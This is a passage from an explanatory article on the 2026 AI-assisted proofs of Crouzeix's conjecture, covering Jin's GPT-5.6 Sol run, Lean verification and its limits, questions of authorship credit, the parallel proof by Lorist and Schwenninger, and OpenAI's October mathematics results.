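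Crouzeix, Greenbaum and Townsend were well qualified to judge the proof. Crouzeix had proved the best earlier bounds, the last of them with Palencia. Greenbaum had worked on the conjecture for more than a decade, studying special families of matrices and searching numerically for a counterexample. Townsend had spent a year finding errors in ChatGPT's attempts to prove the conjecture. They already knew the double-layer calculus, so they could concentrate on the sampling step and the inequality that follows from it.

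A reader can test such an inequality on a case where the answer is known. For weights that add up to mI, Jin's general inequality is, with τ = 1/m,

(2/(1 − τ))Y − YP − PY + ((1 − 2τ)/τ)(P² − P) ≥ 0,

where P = I + τ²T\*T + …, Q = I + τT\*T + … and Y = Q − P. For m = 3, Jin's theorem allows T to have norm at most 3, and he shows that

T = [0 3; 0 0]

reaches this limit. Here T² = 0, so P = diag(1, 2) and Y = diag(0, 2). The top left entry of the left side is 0, and the bottom right entry is

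3 · 2 − 2 · 2 · 2 + 1 · (4 − 2) = 0.

The inequality only just holds, as it should in an extreme case. If Jin had mistakenly written 2.5 instead of 3 in front of Y, the result would be −1, and the formula would rule out a matrix that can occur. The test takes a minute, but it would miss a mistake that made the left side too large.

Later papers provide further evidence. Åhag and colleagues redid and extended the sampling calculation, so they would probably have noticed an error in it. On 24 September, Crouzeix and Greenbaum wrote that the bound of 2 is "now known", citing Jin as well as Lorist and Schwenninger. But their new results use Lorist and Schwenninger's method, so their paper is stronger evidence for the theorem than for Jin's proof.

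### The Lean code

According to 凤凰网, Jin's repository also contains Lean 4 code and an audit of the axioms it uses. Wick describes the code as a formal verification of the proof. Neither account names the code's author, gives its final theorem, or mentions anyone else compiling it. The code was online by 14 August, eighteen days after the first preprint. That would be fast for a doctor working alone, so a language model may have written much of it, but this is a guess.

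Jin's paper contains three results that the code might end with:

- **The completion theorem.** If a function H with positive real part and the right relation to T exists, then ‖T‖ ≤ 2.
- **The bound for special matrices.** If B has distinct eigenvalues and W(B) lies inside a convex region with a smooth boundary, then ‖f(B)‖ ≤ 2 for every permitted f.
- **The full theorem.** This is Crouzeix's conjecture itself, for every square matrix and every polynomial.

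The completion theorem contains the sampling idea and is mostly algebra, so it is probably the easiest part to formalise. But proving the conjecture also requires constructing H from the double-layer integral and taking the two limits that extend the bound from special matrices to arbitrary ones. A formal proof of the bound for special matrices would include the integral but not the limits.

An axiom audit would not show which of these theorems the code proves. Lean lets an author declare any statement an axiom or put a placeholder where a proof is missing. The audit lists the axioms and placeholders a theorem depends on, and for ordinary mathematics these should be only Lean's standard axioms. It does not list hypotheses, which are the conditions a theorem assumes, and the existence of H is a hypothesis of the completion theorem. The audit could therefore list only standard axioms even if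 the code never constructs H.

*Sendov's conjecture in Lean*, a formalisation project about the zeros of polynomials, shows what a good audit includes. One script prints the axioms behind the main results and checks that the code avoids certain shortcuts, including one that makes Lean accept results from compiled code without checking them in its kernel. Another tests whether the proof depends on its numerical certificates, the stored calculations it cites. Anyone whose computer has enough memory can rebuild the project with a few commands. If outsiders rebuilt Jin's code, they would no longer have to take his word that it compiles.

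### What Lean leaves to people

If the code compiles and the audit is clean, the formal theorem follows from Lean's axioms. A person still has to confirm that the formal theorem is Crouzeix's conjecture, because a small change in a definition can make it much weaker.

For example, an author might define the numerical range with vectors of length *at most* one instead of exactly one. For the identity matrix I, the values of x\*Ix then fill the interval from 0 to 1, while the true numerical range contains only 1. With p(z) = z − 1, the conjecture gives ‖p(I)‖ ≤ 0, which is correct because p(I) = 0. The theorem with the altered definition gives the weaker bound ‖p(I)‖ ≤ 2.

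The code could also use the wrong norm. If it used the largest absolute value of any entry instead of the operator norm, the theorem would still be true but much weaker. For example, a 4×4 matrix of ones has largest entry 1 and operator norm 4.

Contradictory hypotheses are worse, because they imply every conclusion. For example, no matrix has an open W(A), since W(A) is always closed, bounded and nonempty. If a theorem assumed that W(A) was open, Lean would accept a proof of a bound with the constant 1.

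Mistakes in formal statements are common enough that *Formal Conjectures*, a public collection of conjectures written in Lean, asks contributors to report and correct them. Crouzeix's conjecture needs only a few definitions, so someone who knows Lean could compare it with a formal statement in far less time than it takes to referee the proof.

Jin's code is one of several computer checks of the conjecture. Luo's two Lean-checked proofs use neither Jin's theorem nor Lorist and Schwenninger's. In September, OpenAI proved a stronger theorem for matrix coefficients that includes the original conjecture as a special case. That theorem also has a Lean-checked proof. These checks confirm the conjecture, but they cannot show whether every line of Jin's paper is right.

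### Which errors each check can catch

| Check | Errors it is good at catching | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agents during the run | Circular arguments and false lemmas | Mistakes that copies of the same model tend to share |
| Reading by specialists | Misused theorems and gaps familiar from earlier attempts | Small slips in calculations, and gaps that an expert fills without noticing |
| Lean | Any false or missing step in the formal proof | A formal theorem that differs from the conjecture, and errors that occur only in the written paper |
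| An independent second proof | A false theorem | Errors in the first proof |

These checks catch different errors. Suppose a draft assumed that any eigenvectors of T would work, even when f takes the same value at two eigenvalues of B. An agent that tested the argument on random matrices would almost certainly miss the problem, because such coincidences almost never happen by chance. A specialist might notice it, or might know the easy fix and read on. Lean would reject the step. A second proof of the conjecture would not reveal the error, because the conjecture would still be true.

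If the paper were correct but the Lean code defined W(A) incorrectly, the kernel would still accept the code, and specialists who read only the paper would find nothing wrong. Only someone who read the formal statement could catch the mistake.

A second proof is most useful for guarding against the possibility that the conjecture is false and everyone has overlooked the same kind of error. By September, *On the abstract approach to spectral constants* credited proofs to Jin, to Lorist and Schwenninger, and to Luo. They all start from the double-layer calculus, so they are not completely independent, but that calculus had been in the literature for decades. Their new steps differ, and each set would have to contain an error for the conjecture to be false.

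### Publication status

The Preprints.org page for Jin's fourth version labels it "not peer-reviewed". Looi still cited that version as a preprint in November, and there was no sign of a journal publication by early December 2026. The proofs by Lorist and Schwenninger and by Luo were also preprints when other authors cited them, so specialists accepted the theorem before any of these proofs had appeared in a journal.

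Referees could still improve Jin's paper by asking him to clarify steps and by checking the results on q-numerical ranges and other regions, which have received less public attention than the proof of the conjecture. Wick thinks journals should start planning how to credit referees and keep waiting times reasonable as AI helps produce more results. He expects junior researchers to wait longest if the system becomes overloaded.

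## What Jin contributed and who gets the credit

In *Crouzeix-Conjecture has fallen*, a post on his blog Quantum Calculus, the mathematician Oliver Knill wrote that "a machine has solved a conjecture in linear algebra". Townsend and Greenbaum titled their essay on the same proof *The Neurosurgery Resident Who Proved Crouzeix's Conjecture*. Dividing the project into tasks makes it easier to judge these descriptions.

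### Who did what

| Task | Who did it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Jin | His emails to Townsend and Greenbaum |
| Knowing the literature | Jin and the model | Jin's February preprint, and the older results used in the proof |
| Writing the prompt | OpenAI, then Jin | The two prompts share most of their rules |
| Letting the run go on | Jin, through rules he set in advance | The prompt, and reports that he did not intervene |
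| Finding the new step | The model | Jin's disclosure statement |
| Judging the output | The agents, then Jin, then three specialists | The prompt, the date of the first preprint, and Townsend and Greenbaum's essay |
| Writing the paper | Jin, with help from ChatGPT | Jin's disclosure statement |
| Formalising the proof | Unknown | Jin published the Lean code, but the reports don't name its author |
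| Finding experts | Partly chance | ChatGPT sent Townsend a link to the preprint |
| Publishing the record | Jin | His GitHub repository |

Much of this evidence comes from Jin himself. The main exceptions are OpenAI's prompt, the dates of the preprints and the specialists' reading of the proof.

Jin chose the problem because he liked its short statement and its geometry. It was also a good problem to give to a machine. Brett Wick of Washington University in St. Louis lists features that may make a problem suitable for a long automated search, including an exact target, several different formulations, intermediate claims that are easy to test on small cases, and existing theory that is almost sufficient. Crouzeix's conjecture has all of these. Problems that need an entirely new theory are probably much less suitable. Wick compiled his list after the proof, and there is no sign that Jin used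 similar criteria. Wick would like advisers to go through such a checklist with students choosing a topic.

Once the run had started, Jin had to do little to let it continue. His rules already barred the model from returning a partial result, and according to 网易 he left for work after starting it.

Judging the output was harder. Jin posted the first preprint on 27 July, three days before Townsend saw it, and no account mentions a specialist who read it earlier. He apparently had to decide without a specialist's help whether the argument was good enough to publish under his name. He may have worked through every line, or relied partly on the agents' checks and on further questions to ChatGPT. How much credit he deserves for this judgment depends on which he did and how much of the mathematics he already knew.

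### The February preprint

The best evidence of what Jin knew is *Degeneracy of the Operator-Valued Poisson Kernel near the Numerical Range Boundary*, the 33-page preprint he posted on 9 February. The kernel in the title, M(σ), is π times the matrix weight that the double-layer calculus assigns to a boundary point σ of a convex region Ω.

If Ω contains W(A) with room to spare, all eigenvalues of M(σ) are positive. Earlier work used this fact for a fixed region. Jin asked what happens to the eigenvalues when Ω shrinks towards W(A).

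The answer depends on a distance δ. Draw the tangent line to Ω at σ, then slide it inwards without turning it until it touches W(A). The distance it has moved is δ. With ν again standing for the outward direction at σ, Jin starts from the identity

(σI − A)\* M(σ) (σI − A) = ½[ν̄(σI − A) + (ν̄(σI − A))\*].

The smallest eigenvalue of the right side is exactly δ. Undoing the multiplication by σI − A on the left side then gives bounds on the smallest eigenvalue of M(σ):

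δ/‖σI − A‖² ≤ smallest eigenvalue of M(σ) ≤ δ‖(σI − A)⁻¹‖².

If σ approaches a boundary point of W(A) that is not an eigenvalue of A, the norm on the right stays bounded while δ goes to 0. The smallest eigenvalue of M(σ) must therefore go to 0, at a rate proportional to δ.

For A = [0 1; 0 0], W(A) is the disc of radius ½ around 0. If Ω is a slightly larger disc of radius r, the two eigenvalues of M(σ) are

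(r − ½)/r² and (r + ½)/r².

At r = 1 they are 0.5 and 1.5. At r = 0.51 the smaller is about 0.04 and the larger is about 3.9.

The number of eigenvalues that go to 0 can also reveal the shape of W(A). Near a typical curved part of the boundary only one eigenvalue is small, but two or more small eigenvalues indicate a flat side, so Jin calls this count a "face detector". His example is the diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1 + 2i, 0 and −1, whose numerical range is a triangle with a vertical side from 1 to 1 + 2i. At a point 0.01 to the right of that side's midpoint, M(σ) has two eigenvalues of about 0.01, and the others are about 0.5 and 0.4. Jin proves that the face detector works under certain conditions and tests his predictions numerically in Python.

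If a boundary point is itself an eigenvalue of A, however, at least one eigenvalue of M(σ) grows like 1/ε as the distance ε to that point goes to 0. In the abstract of the 11 February version, Jin adds that, as a result, computer calculations with these integrals become unstable when the region fits too closely around W(A).

The February preprint does not lower the constant in Crouzeix's conjecture. Its main results are about the weights themselves and do not bound the norm of f(A). Those results are also unnecessary for the July proof, which only requires that the weights are never negative, so an eigenvalue of 0.04 works as well as one of 0.5. Jin does not cite the preprint in *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set*.

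The two papers nevertheless have much in common. The identity above also makes the weights positive in the July proof. Both papers surround W(A) with the set of all points less than ε away from it, and both use the same 2×2 matrix as an example. Jin therefore had the geometric part of the later proof in February, but not the sampling step.

### Did the preprint influence the run?

Jin does not appear to have put anything from the February preprint into the July prompt. Neither Wick nor 凤凰网 mentions a hint about the double-layer calculus, and the rules barred the model from using local files and earlier conversations. The calculus was already standard, so the model didn't need the preprint to learn about it.

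Jin's knowledge could have influenced the prompt less directly. To replace OpenAI's list of partial results that would not count as a proof, he had to know which special cases and weaker constants mathematicians had already obtained. The wording of the problem could also have favoured one approach. The prompt is on GitHub for anyone who wants to check.

### How much of an outsider was Jin?

Most descriptions of Jin concern his training, and there is no reason to doubt them. Townsend and Greenbaum describe him as having "no specialized training in mathematics", in the passage that Kottke quotes. 网易 goes further and claims that his career had nothing to do with mathematics. Its headline also calls him an intern, although the article correctly calls him a resident. 凤凰网 also presents him as far removed from mathematics and doesn't mention the February preprint.

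That preprint makes it hard to call Jin a complete outsider. He stated Crouzeix's conjecture and the best constant then known in its opening paragraph. Seven of its 14 references are about the conjecture or the double-layer calculus, and he cited all seven again in the paper with the proof. One is a 2025 article on the calculus by Felix Schwenninger and Jens de Vries. Schwenninger later wrote the other proof of the conjecture with Emiel Lorist, so Jin had been reading recent work by one of the specialists closest to a solution.

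The main uncertainty is whether Jin also had help from a language model in February. The February preprint has no statement about AI at its beginning or just before the references, where he put the disclosure in the later paper, but he may still have used AI. If a model did much of the work, the preprint is weaker evidence of his own command of the subject. It would still show that he had chosen this area and followed its literature months before GPT-5.6 came out.

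Jin worked in a hospital and had no mathematics degree, but he already knew this problem. Someone who had never heard of the numerical range could also have pasted the conjecture into OpenAI's prompt, but would have found it much harder to tell whether the result was a proof.

### Jin's account of his role

Jin has said little in public about his part in the work. The disclosure statement in his paper credits ChatGPT with "the idea of sampling the matrix Herglotz kernel" and identifies three numbered formulas in the proof that came from this idea.

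Jin writes, "The human author assumes full responsibility for the correctness of all mathematical statements". He also takes responsibility for the citations. He does not say that he found the rest of the argument himself, though readers could easily get that impression because his disclosure credits ChatGPT with only one mathematical idea. If the run returned a complete proof, the model did more than the disclosure suggests. Comparing the log with the first manuscript might settle this.

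The disclosure is also in an odd place, near the end of the paper under the heading "Data Availability Statement", where few readers would look for the origin of the main idea. Neither the abstract nor the introduction mentions ChatGPT, and OpenAI's prompt is missing from the acknowledgements and the references.

### Who should get the credit?

The title of Townsend and Greenbaum's essay fits much of what Jin did. Jin picked the problem, started the search, published the result and took responsibility for it. But the word "proved" in the title would normally mean that Jin found the argument, and Jin says the decisive idea came from ChatGPT. In the essay itself, Townsend and Greenbaum are more careful and write that Jin solved the conjecture "working with a large language model".

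If a mathematician had suggested the sample points to Jin, as ChatGPT did, most people in the field would have expected that person to be listed as an author. Elijah Winners's simplification was a smaller contribution, for which an acknowledgement is normal. Describing ChatGPT as a tool that helped with the writing therefore understates what it contributed.

Knill, by contrast, understates Jin's role. He refers to Jin only as the surgeon "who prompted the AI", which omits Jin's choice of problem and everything he did after the run. Knill also guesses that Jin's interest came from conformal maps (transformations of the plane that preserve angles), but Jin has said he came to matrix analysis through his research on ultrasound.

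Weisstein writes in the MathWorld entry that Jin gave a proof "with the key argument generated by GPT-5.6 Sol". This matches the task list more closely than the other short descriptions do, because it credits Jin with presenting the proof and the model with the main idea. It also identifies the model, which Jin's paper does not, but it leaves out OpenAI's part in the prompt.

Mathematicians and AI companies also disagree about credit in general. In June 2026, 16 researchers from 15 universities published the Leiden Declaration, according to Fortune (2026). Thousands of mathematicians have signed the declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI, by contrast, signs its mathematical papers as a company, and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author, as Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*

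Jin's paper follows the Leiden rule, since he is its only author. The rule works well for assigning responsibility, because Jin can correct or withdraw the paper if someone finds an error, and he can answer questions from a specialist such as Crouzeix. It works less well for the new step, because no human is known to have thought of those sample points before the run. Giving humans all the credit therefore means either crediting Jin with an idea he says he didn't have or leaving the idea without an originator.

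OpenAI's practice of signing papers as a company makes more sense when its own staff choose the problem, write the prompt and check the result, because the company can then take responsibility for the whole project. Even then, readers can't tell from the signature which employees did the work. In Jin's case, OpenAI supplied the model and most of the rules in the prompt, but there is no sign that anyone there chose Crouzeix's conjecture for him or checked his paper. If OpenAI had signed the paper instead of Jin, readers would not have known who chose the problem or who checked the paper.

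Under Anthropic's practice, the model would get credit for the new step. Listing GPT-5.6 Sol as the author of Jin's paper would have shown readers at once where the main idea came from. But the model did not decide to publish, and it cannot be accountable for a mistake the way a person can. Naming the model alone would also have been misleading, because Jin and Winners both contributed to the final version.

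Much of the disagreement arises because an author normally both contributes ideas and answers for the result, but in this project the main idea came from the model and Jin was responsible for the result. A short list of contributions, which many scientific journals already print for human authors, would describe this better than a single name. The list could name Jin as the author and credit GPT-5.6 Sol with the sampling step, OpenAI with the original prompt and Winners with the simplification.

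Even that list would omit the people who built the theory. Schwenninger shares the credit for his own proof with Crouzeix, Lorist and de Vries in an interview (ter Denge, *UT researcher cracks 20-year-old maths problem*), saying, "We only put in the final piece." Jin's proof was also a final piece added to earlier work. Mathematicians usually credit such work by citing it, and Jin cites the results he builds on.

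Jin seems to have made little difference to when the conjecture was proved. Without him, Lorist and Schwenninger would probably still have proved it in early August. There is also no evidence that he was close to a proof without the model. But mathematicians normally credit whoever publishes a correct proof first, even if someone else would have found one a week later, and they have no good reason to apply a stricter rule to Jin.

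### How mathematicians reacted

The proof shocked Townsend and Greenbaum, according to 凤凰网. In their essay, they expect people outside professional mathematics to make major contributions with AI more and more often, and they foresee "a golden age for results in applied mathematics". They also expect experts to do most of the checking, and they don't know whether universities can absorb so many results or whether anyone will have time to digest them.

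Jin's proof was short and settled a famous problem, and three of the people best able to judge it wanted to read it. An unknown author with a correct proof of a less famous conjecture could wait much longer for a reader. Lean can do part of the checking, but it doesn't help people understand a proof. Yuen makes this complaint about another AI result in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, where he writes that a Lean proof exists but "that doesn't give me any understanding".

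Wick also expects selecting, organising and understanding results to become harder than producing them. He thinks mathematicians may increasingly design and manage searches. They would choose problems and families of approaches, notice when two arguments are really the same, and decide which lemmas deserve more computing time.

Jin did only some of this work. He chose the problem and adapted the rules, but left the agents to compare arguments and decide which lemmas to pursue. Wick's description better fits a specialist who keeps directing the search than someone who starts a run and leaves. If runs like Jin's become reliable, such a manager may have less to do than Wick expects. The manager would still have to choose the problem and judge the result, and both are easier for someone who knows the field.

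Wick also worries about what AI will do to careers. A difficult argument that once took an expert six months may count for much less if a machine can routinely produce something comparable. This matters most to job seekers, since hiring committees will want to know what a candidate actually did. He therefore recommends that mathematicians disclose their use of AI in papers, job talks and CVs without waiting for journals or universities to agree on a policy. He considers Jin's repository a reasonable model for this.

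The repository is a better model for disclosing AI use than the paper, which doesn't reproduce the prompt. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine. But a hiring committee learns little from a bare statement that the author used AI. Jin refers to particular formulas, which is much more informative, and other authors could easily do the same.

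Knill reacts mostly with regret. He calls the conjecture "a beautiful problem, now reduced to junk" and compares AI to a cancer that eats away at such problems. He mentions Sendov's conjecture, about the zeros of polynomials, as another loss. But he acknowledges that humans can still digest and verify the proof of Crouzeix's conjecture.

Knill is right that something has been lost, though "junk" is too harsh for a theorem that other mathematicians began to extend within weeks. For two decades, people could make progress on the conjecture by proving it for one more family of matrices or by finding a slightly better bound. Many of those papers contain methods that are still useful, but the special cases they prove now follow from the general theorem, so a student can no longer start with one and hope to contribute to the solution.

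Yuen has a similar worry about his own field, though he is also in awe of the results and excited to learn from them. He has spent 15 years on a handful of favourite problems and wonders what he will do once AI has solved them, because "it's not so easy to find a favorite problem". Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London was more cheerful in July, telling Fortune that it was "a great time to be alive" when an AI-assisted counterexample disproved the Jacobian conjecture.

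New problems may also be solved quickly. Jin's paper of 7 August ends with a list of open questions, including the version of Crouzeix's conjecture for polynomials with matrix coefficients. OpenAI had a proof of that version 47 days later.

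## Two specialists, the same model and a shorter proof

Emiel Lorist and Felix Schwenninger used the Pro version of GPT-5.6 Sol on the same conjecture on 25 and 26 July 2026, just before Jin posted his preprint, so ChatGPT could not have found his proof on the web. They learned of Jin's paper on 28 July and posted their own on 4 August. The July dates come from their paper's disclosure statement.

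They asked the model to review the existing proofs of the constant 1 + √2 and to find a place where estimates involving the powers f, f², f³ and so on could improve. The exchanges led to what they call a key observation, that one bound controls a certain error for every power at once. This gave them a preliminary result and later a general lemma. They write that they fully developed, checked and wrote the final proof themselves. They don't say how much of the lemma they had by 28 July, when they learned that someone else had reached the constant 2.

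Schwenninger had been working on the problem for much longer. He told ter Denge that about ten years earlier, as a postdoc at a conference in San José, he found a much simpler way to get the bound of 2.414. The next breakthrough came in July, when Lorist showed him results from ChatGPT that fitted those earlier insights. Asked whether ChatGPT had solved the problem, Schwenninger said no, because it had suggested an approach that matched their own guesses. But he also spoke of "the idea of ChatGPT", and it is unclear from his comments or the disclosure who first suggested using all the powers.

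### Using every power of f

As in Jin's proof, let f satisfy |f(z)| ≤ 1 on a convex region slightly larger than W(A), and write T = f(A) and κ = ‖T‖. The function fⁿ also has absolute value at most 1, so the double-layer identity holds for it too. After taking conjugate transposes, it becomes

2Φ(fⁿ)\* = T\*ⁿ + Eₙ, for n = 1, 2, 3, …

Here Eₙ is the companion term for fⁿ. It commutes with T because it is a function of A, and Crouzeix's 2007 estimate gives ‖Eₙ‖ ≤ 9.08 for every n.

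Suppose that κ > 1, and let x be a vector of length one that T stretches as much as possible, so that T\*Tx = κ²x. The proof follows the numbers

mₙ = the real part of x\*EₙTⁿx.

They cannot become arbitrarily large or small, because Eₙ and Tⁿ are both bounded. Lorist and Schwenninger show that this would be impossible if κ were greater than 2.

Their tool is an error vector at each boundary point σ,

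u(σ) = f̄(σ)Tx − κx,

where f̄ is the complex conjugate of f. Write ‖u‖² for the average of its squared length around the boundary, using the matrix weights of the double-layer calculus. Averaging f̄ⁿu with the same weights gives the vector

dₙ = Φ(fⁿ⁺¹)\*Tx − κΦ(fⁿ)\*x.

Averaging cannot increase length, and |f̄ⁿ| ≤ 1, so ‖dₙ‖ ≤ ‖u‖ for every n. This observation came out of the exchanges with ChatGPT.

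Replacing both Φ terms by means of the identity and multiplying by x\*Tⁿ on the left gives

κmₙ − mₙ₊₁ = κ(κ − 1)‖T\*ⁿx‖² − 2 Re (T\*ⁿx)\*dₙ.

If a stands for the length of T\*ⁿx, the right side is at least κ(κ − 1)a² − 2a‖u‖. This is a quadratic in a, and its smallest value gives the lower bound

κmₙ − mₙ₊₁ ≥ −‖u‖²/(κ(κ − 1)).

The bound is the same for every n. Now divide the inequality for n by κⁿ⁻¹ and add them all up. On the left, m₂ cancels, then m₃, and so on, until only κm₁ remains. On the right is a geometric series, and the result is

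κm₁ ≥ −‖u‖²/(κ − 1)².

Expanding ‖u‖² and using the identity for n = 1 gives an estimate in the other direction:

‖u‖² ≤ 2κ² − κ³ − κm₁.

Together, the two estimates give

‖u‖²(1 − 1/(κ − 1)²) ≤ κ²(2 − κ).

If κ were greater than 2, the left side would be at least 0 and the right side would be negative. So κ ≤ 2.

### Why one power gives only 1 + √2

Someone who uses only n = 1 has the estimate for ‖u‖² but not the sum. Since ‖u‖² cannot be negative, that estimate gives

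κ ≤ 1 + √(1 − m₁).

Earlier work had shown that m₁ ≥ −1 when f maximizes ‖f(A)‖. Setting m₁ = −1 gives 1 + √2.

Schwenninger and Jens de Vries pointed out in 2025 that the same formula would give 2 immediately if m₁ were never negative. In a 2026 paper, Javad Mashreghi and others proved that m₁ ≥ 0 for 2×2 matrices when the region is W(A) itself. But some 3×3 matrices have a negative m₁, so this approach could not settle the whole conjecture. Lorist and Schwenninger instead allow m₁ to be negative and look at what happens to m₂, m₃ and the rest.

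For example, suppose κ = 2.4 and m₁ = −1. The n = 1 estimate allows this, with ‖u‖² at most 0.096. The lower bound on κmₙ − mₙ₊₁ then forces m₂ to be at most about −2.4, m₃ at most −5.7 and m₄ at most −13.6. Continuing in this way puts m₇ below −187. But Crouzeix's bounds from 2007 are 9.08 for the companion and 11.08 for Tⁿ, so no mₙ can be below about −101. A norm of 2.4 is therefore impossible in this case.

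The example uses no estimate newer than 2007. Lorist and Schwenninger likewise remark that Crouzeix's paper of that year already contained nearly all the facts they needed. Their main additions are the explicit formula for the companion and their use of Φ(1) = I. This equation means that the weights add up to the identity matrix, so averaging leaves the length of a constant vector unchanged.

That condition also explains why the abstract example in which 1 + √2 is exact does not rule out the proof. In that example, from Clouâtre, Ostermann and Ransford, the companion of the constant function 1 is −1, according to *On the abstract approach to spectral constants*. The identity then gives 2Φ(1) = I − I = 0, so the weights add up to zero and the lemma does not apply.

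### Two ways of working

| | Jin | Lorist and Schwenninger |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | One run without human replies | Exchanges on two days |
| Model's working time | About sixteen hours | Not disclosed |
| Decisive idea | Sample points, from ChatGPT | One error bound for all powers, from exchanges with ChatGPT |
| Final proof | Jin, with some help from ChatGPT | The two authors |
| Background | Self-taught beyond basic courses | Schwenninger had worked on the problem for about ten years |

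Both proofs use all the powers of f. Jin combines them into one function and chooses points at which the companion cancels. Lorist and Schwenninger keep the companion and show that it would have to grow without limit if the norm were above 2. Neither proof needs the bound |g(z)| ≤ 1 on the companion g, which had been Crouzeix and Palencia's main new ingredient. The same model, in two unrelated sessions, helped people move away from the estimate that had held the record since 2017.

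The specialists did not have to trust the model as much, because they could see at once whether a suggestion fitted the theory and needed only one useful observation from it. Jin needed a complete or nearly complete argument because he had no comparable experience to help him fill gaps. But many more people can use his method, since few have spent ten years on the problem they want to solve.

Lorist and Schwenninger's expertise also made the proof shorter and the result easier to reuse. Their lemma and its proof take about a page and work directly in infinite-dimensional spaces, without eigenvectors or nearby matrices. Jin's theorem also extends to infinite dimensions, but he derives this from the finite case. For weights that sum to mI with m ≥ 2, both methods give the bound m. Lorist and Schwenninger's version also covers m < 2, where the bound is 1 + √(m/2).

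Neither method directly proves the version with matrix coefficients. The lemma requires T and Eₙ to commute, and they may not when f has matrix values. Schwenninger told ter Denge that AI could not yet solve the remaining variant of the conjecture. If he meant this version, he was too pessimistic, because OpenAI had a proof in September.

In the week the paper came out, Schwenninger was due to give a keynote on failed attempts to prove the conjecture at IWOTA, an operator theory conference in Canada. He rewrote the talk to present the proof. He found the atmosphere strange because the audience was pleased about the result but wary of AI, and some feared they would soon be redundant.

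### A third author and an abstract version

Qinyu Luo, who works at the technology company ByteDance in Beijing, posted two more proofs on 28 August. Luo credits GPT-5.6 Sol, used through OpenAI's coding tool Codex, with helping substantively to discover, develop and check both. The model also wrote substantial parts of the Lean code. Luo directed the work, chose and combined the strategies, and reviewed the arguments.

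Both of Luo's proofs use the numbers mₙ from the lemma. The first uses a different rule linking each number to the next to show that the numbers would grow without bound if the norm exceeded 2. The second reaches a contradiction by showing that a sum of nonnegative squared quantities is zero even though at least one of them is positive. It also rules out a norm of exactly 2 for the functions it considers, which have absolute value 1 everywhere on the boundary of a region strictly larger than W(A).

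Luo's code imports basic parts of Jin's Lean package, such as its treatment of the numerical range, but not the package's own theorem with the constant 2. Someone other than Jin has therefore compiled at least part of the package.

Luo's work is weaker evidence of how easy the conjecture was to solve than the two earlier proofs are, because Luo knew both earlier papers and, by late August, anyone trying the problem knew that the conjecture was true.

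*On the abstract approach to spectral constants*, which Catalin Badea, Ryan O'Loughlin and Jani Virtanen finished on 1 September, proves the Clouâtre–Ostermann–Ransford conjecture. Here a rule θ assigns a matrix to each function in some collection, respecting sums and products. A companion function α(h) goes with each function h, and the rule for averaging is

Φ(h) = ½(θ(h) + θ(α(h))\*).

The conjecture was that if α(1) = 1 and the norm of Φ(h) never exceeds the maximum of |h|, then the norm of θ(h) is at most twice that maximum. This statement involves no convex region, so there is no boundary to integrate around. Badea and colleagues apply Φ to the function Jin used, (1 + wh)/(1 − wh). A standard theorem then gives an average with positive weights, and the constant 2 follows from Lorist and Schwenninger's lemma.

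Jin's sampling argument was also useful, because Åhag and colleagues built on it to prove the matrix-coefficient version for up to three rows. Looi reports having another proof of that case in early August and sending it to colleagues that month. So several groups were getting new results from old tools within weeks of one another.

### The prompt, the model or the problem?

Jin's success could be due to his prompt, the new model, or a problem that was already close to being solved. The second proof helps distinguish between these explanations.

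Jin's prompt was not necessary, since Lorist and Schwenninger reached the constant 2 without an autonomous team of agents with rules about approach families. However, their knowledge could replace part of the prompt, because an expert can recognise a circular argument or a disguised version of the conjecture and steer the next question away from it. The prompt may therefore still have been important for Jin.

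Other results from 2026 also suggest that elaborate instructions matter less than the model. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician behind the Jacobian counterexample, said that the public Claude Fable reproduced about half of OpenAI's ten August results within 24 hours. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Fable had a generic prompt, no internet and no human help. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt to a single agent. Most of them therefore didn't use a team like Jin's, though a single prompt can still be long.

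The model would explain the timing well. The best constant had not improved for nine years, and then three sets of authors used GPT-5.6 Sol to prove the conjecture within two months of the model's public release. Conjectures in unrelated fields were also proved in the same period, including the cycle double cover conjecture, which is about networks, and Sendov's conjecture, which is about polynomials. Sendov's conjecture states that if all of a polynomial's zeros lie in the unit disc, each zero is within distance 1 of a critical point, where the polynomial's derivative vanishes. On 12 August, Tao (2026) explained Lech Mazur's AI-assisted proof in *A digestion of the proof of Sendov’s conjecture*.

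The model alone does not explain why this conjecture fell while many others stayed open. Brett Wick of Washington University in St. Louis suggests that it was unusually "ripe", meaning that the necessary mathematics existed but nobody had combined it in the right way. He lists seven features that may make a problem suitable for a broad automated search:

- a precise target;
- many genuinely different formulations;
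- intermediate claims that are cheap to disprove;
- small or computable cases that expose bad ideas;
- a large body of theory that is almost enough;
- identifiable lemmas at which progress gets stuck;
- a realistic chance that one new inequality, identity or structural observation removes most of the difficulty.

Crouzeix's conjecture fits the last two items on the list especially well. Specialists had traced much of the difficulty to the sign of m₁, and a short inequality for all the powers avoided that difficulty. Problems with misleading small cases would fit the list poorly.

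Wick drew up the list after the proof, so a fair test would be to score open problems on the seven features before a model tries them, then check whether the high-scoring problems are solved more often. By this standard, the problem had also been a good candidate for at least nine years, so the features cannot explain why it was solved in July 2026. Most plausibly, the state of the theory made the problem a good candidate, and the new model made the missing step much easier to find. The prompt then let someone without specialist training use that model.

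### OpenAI's October results

The number of failures matters as much as the number of successes. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers, sorted into 372 groups of results, and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The collection includes the Unique Games Conjecture and many other well-known problems.

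*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 problems had full solutions and another 27% had solutions in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems the model tried. Including the special cases raises the share to about 8%.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, but gives no figure for failed attempts. Some accounts give the impression that the model spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems. If failed attempts did take just as long, OpenAI used about 51 hours of Pro thinking for every full solution. They may well have taken longer, since a model can stop once it has a proof, while a failed attempt has no equally clear stopping point.

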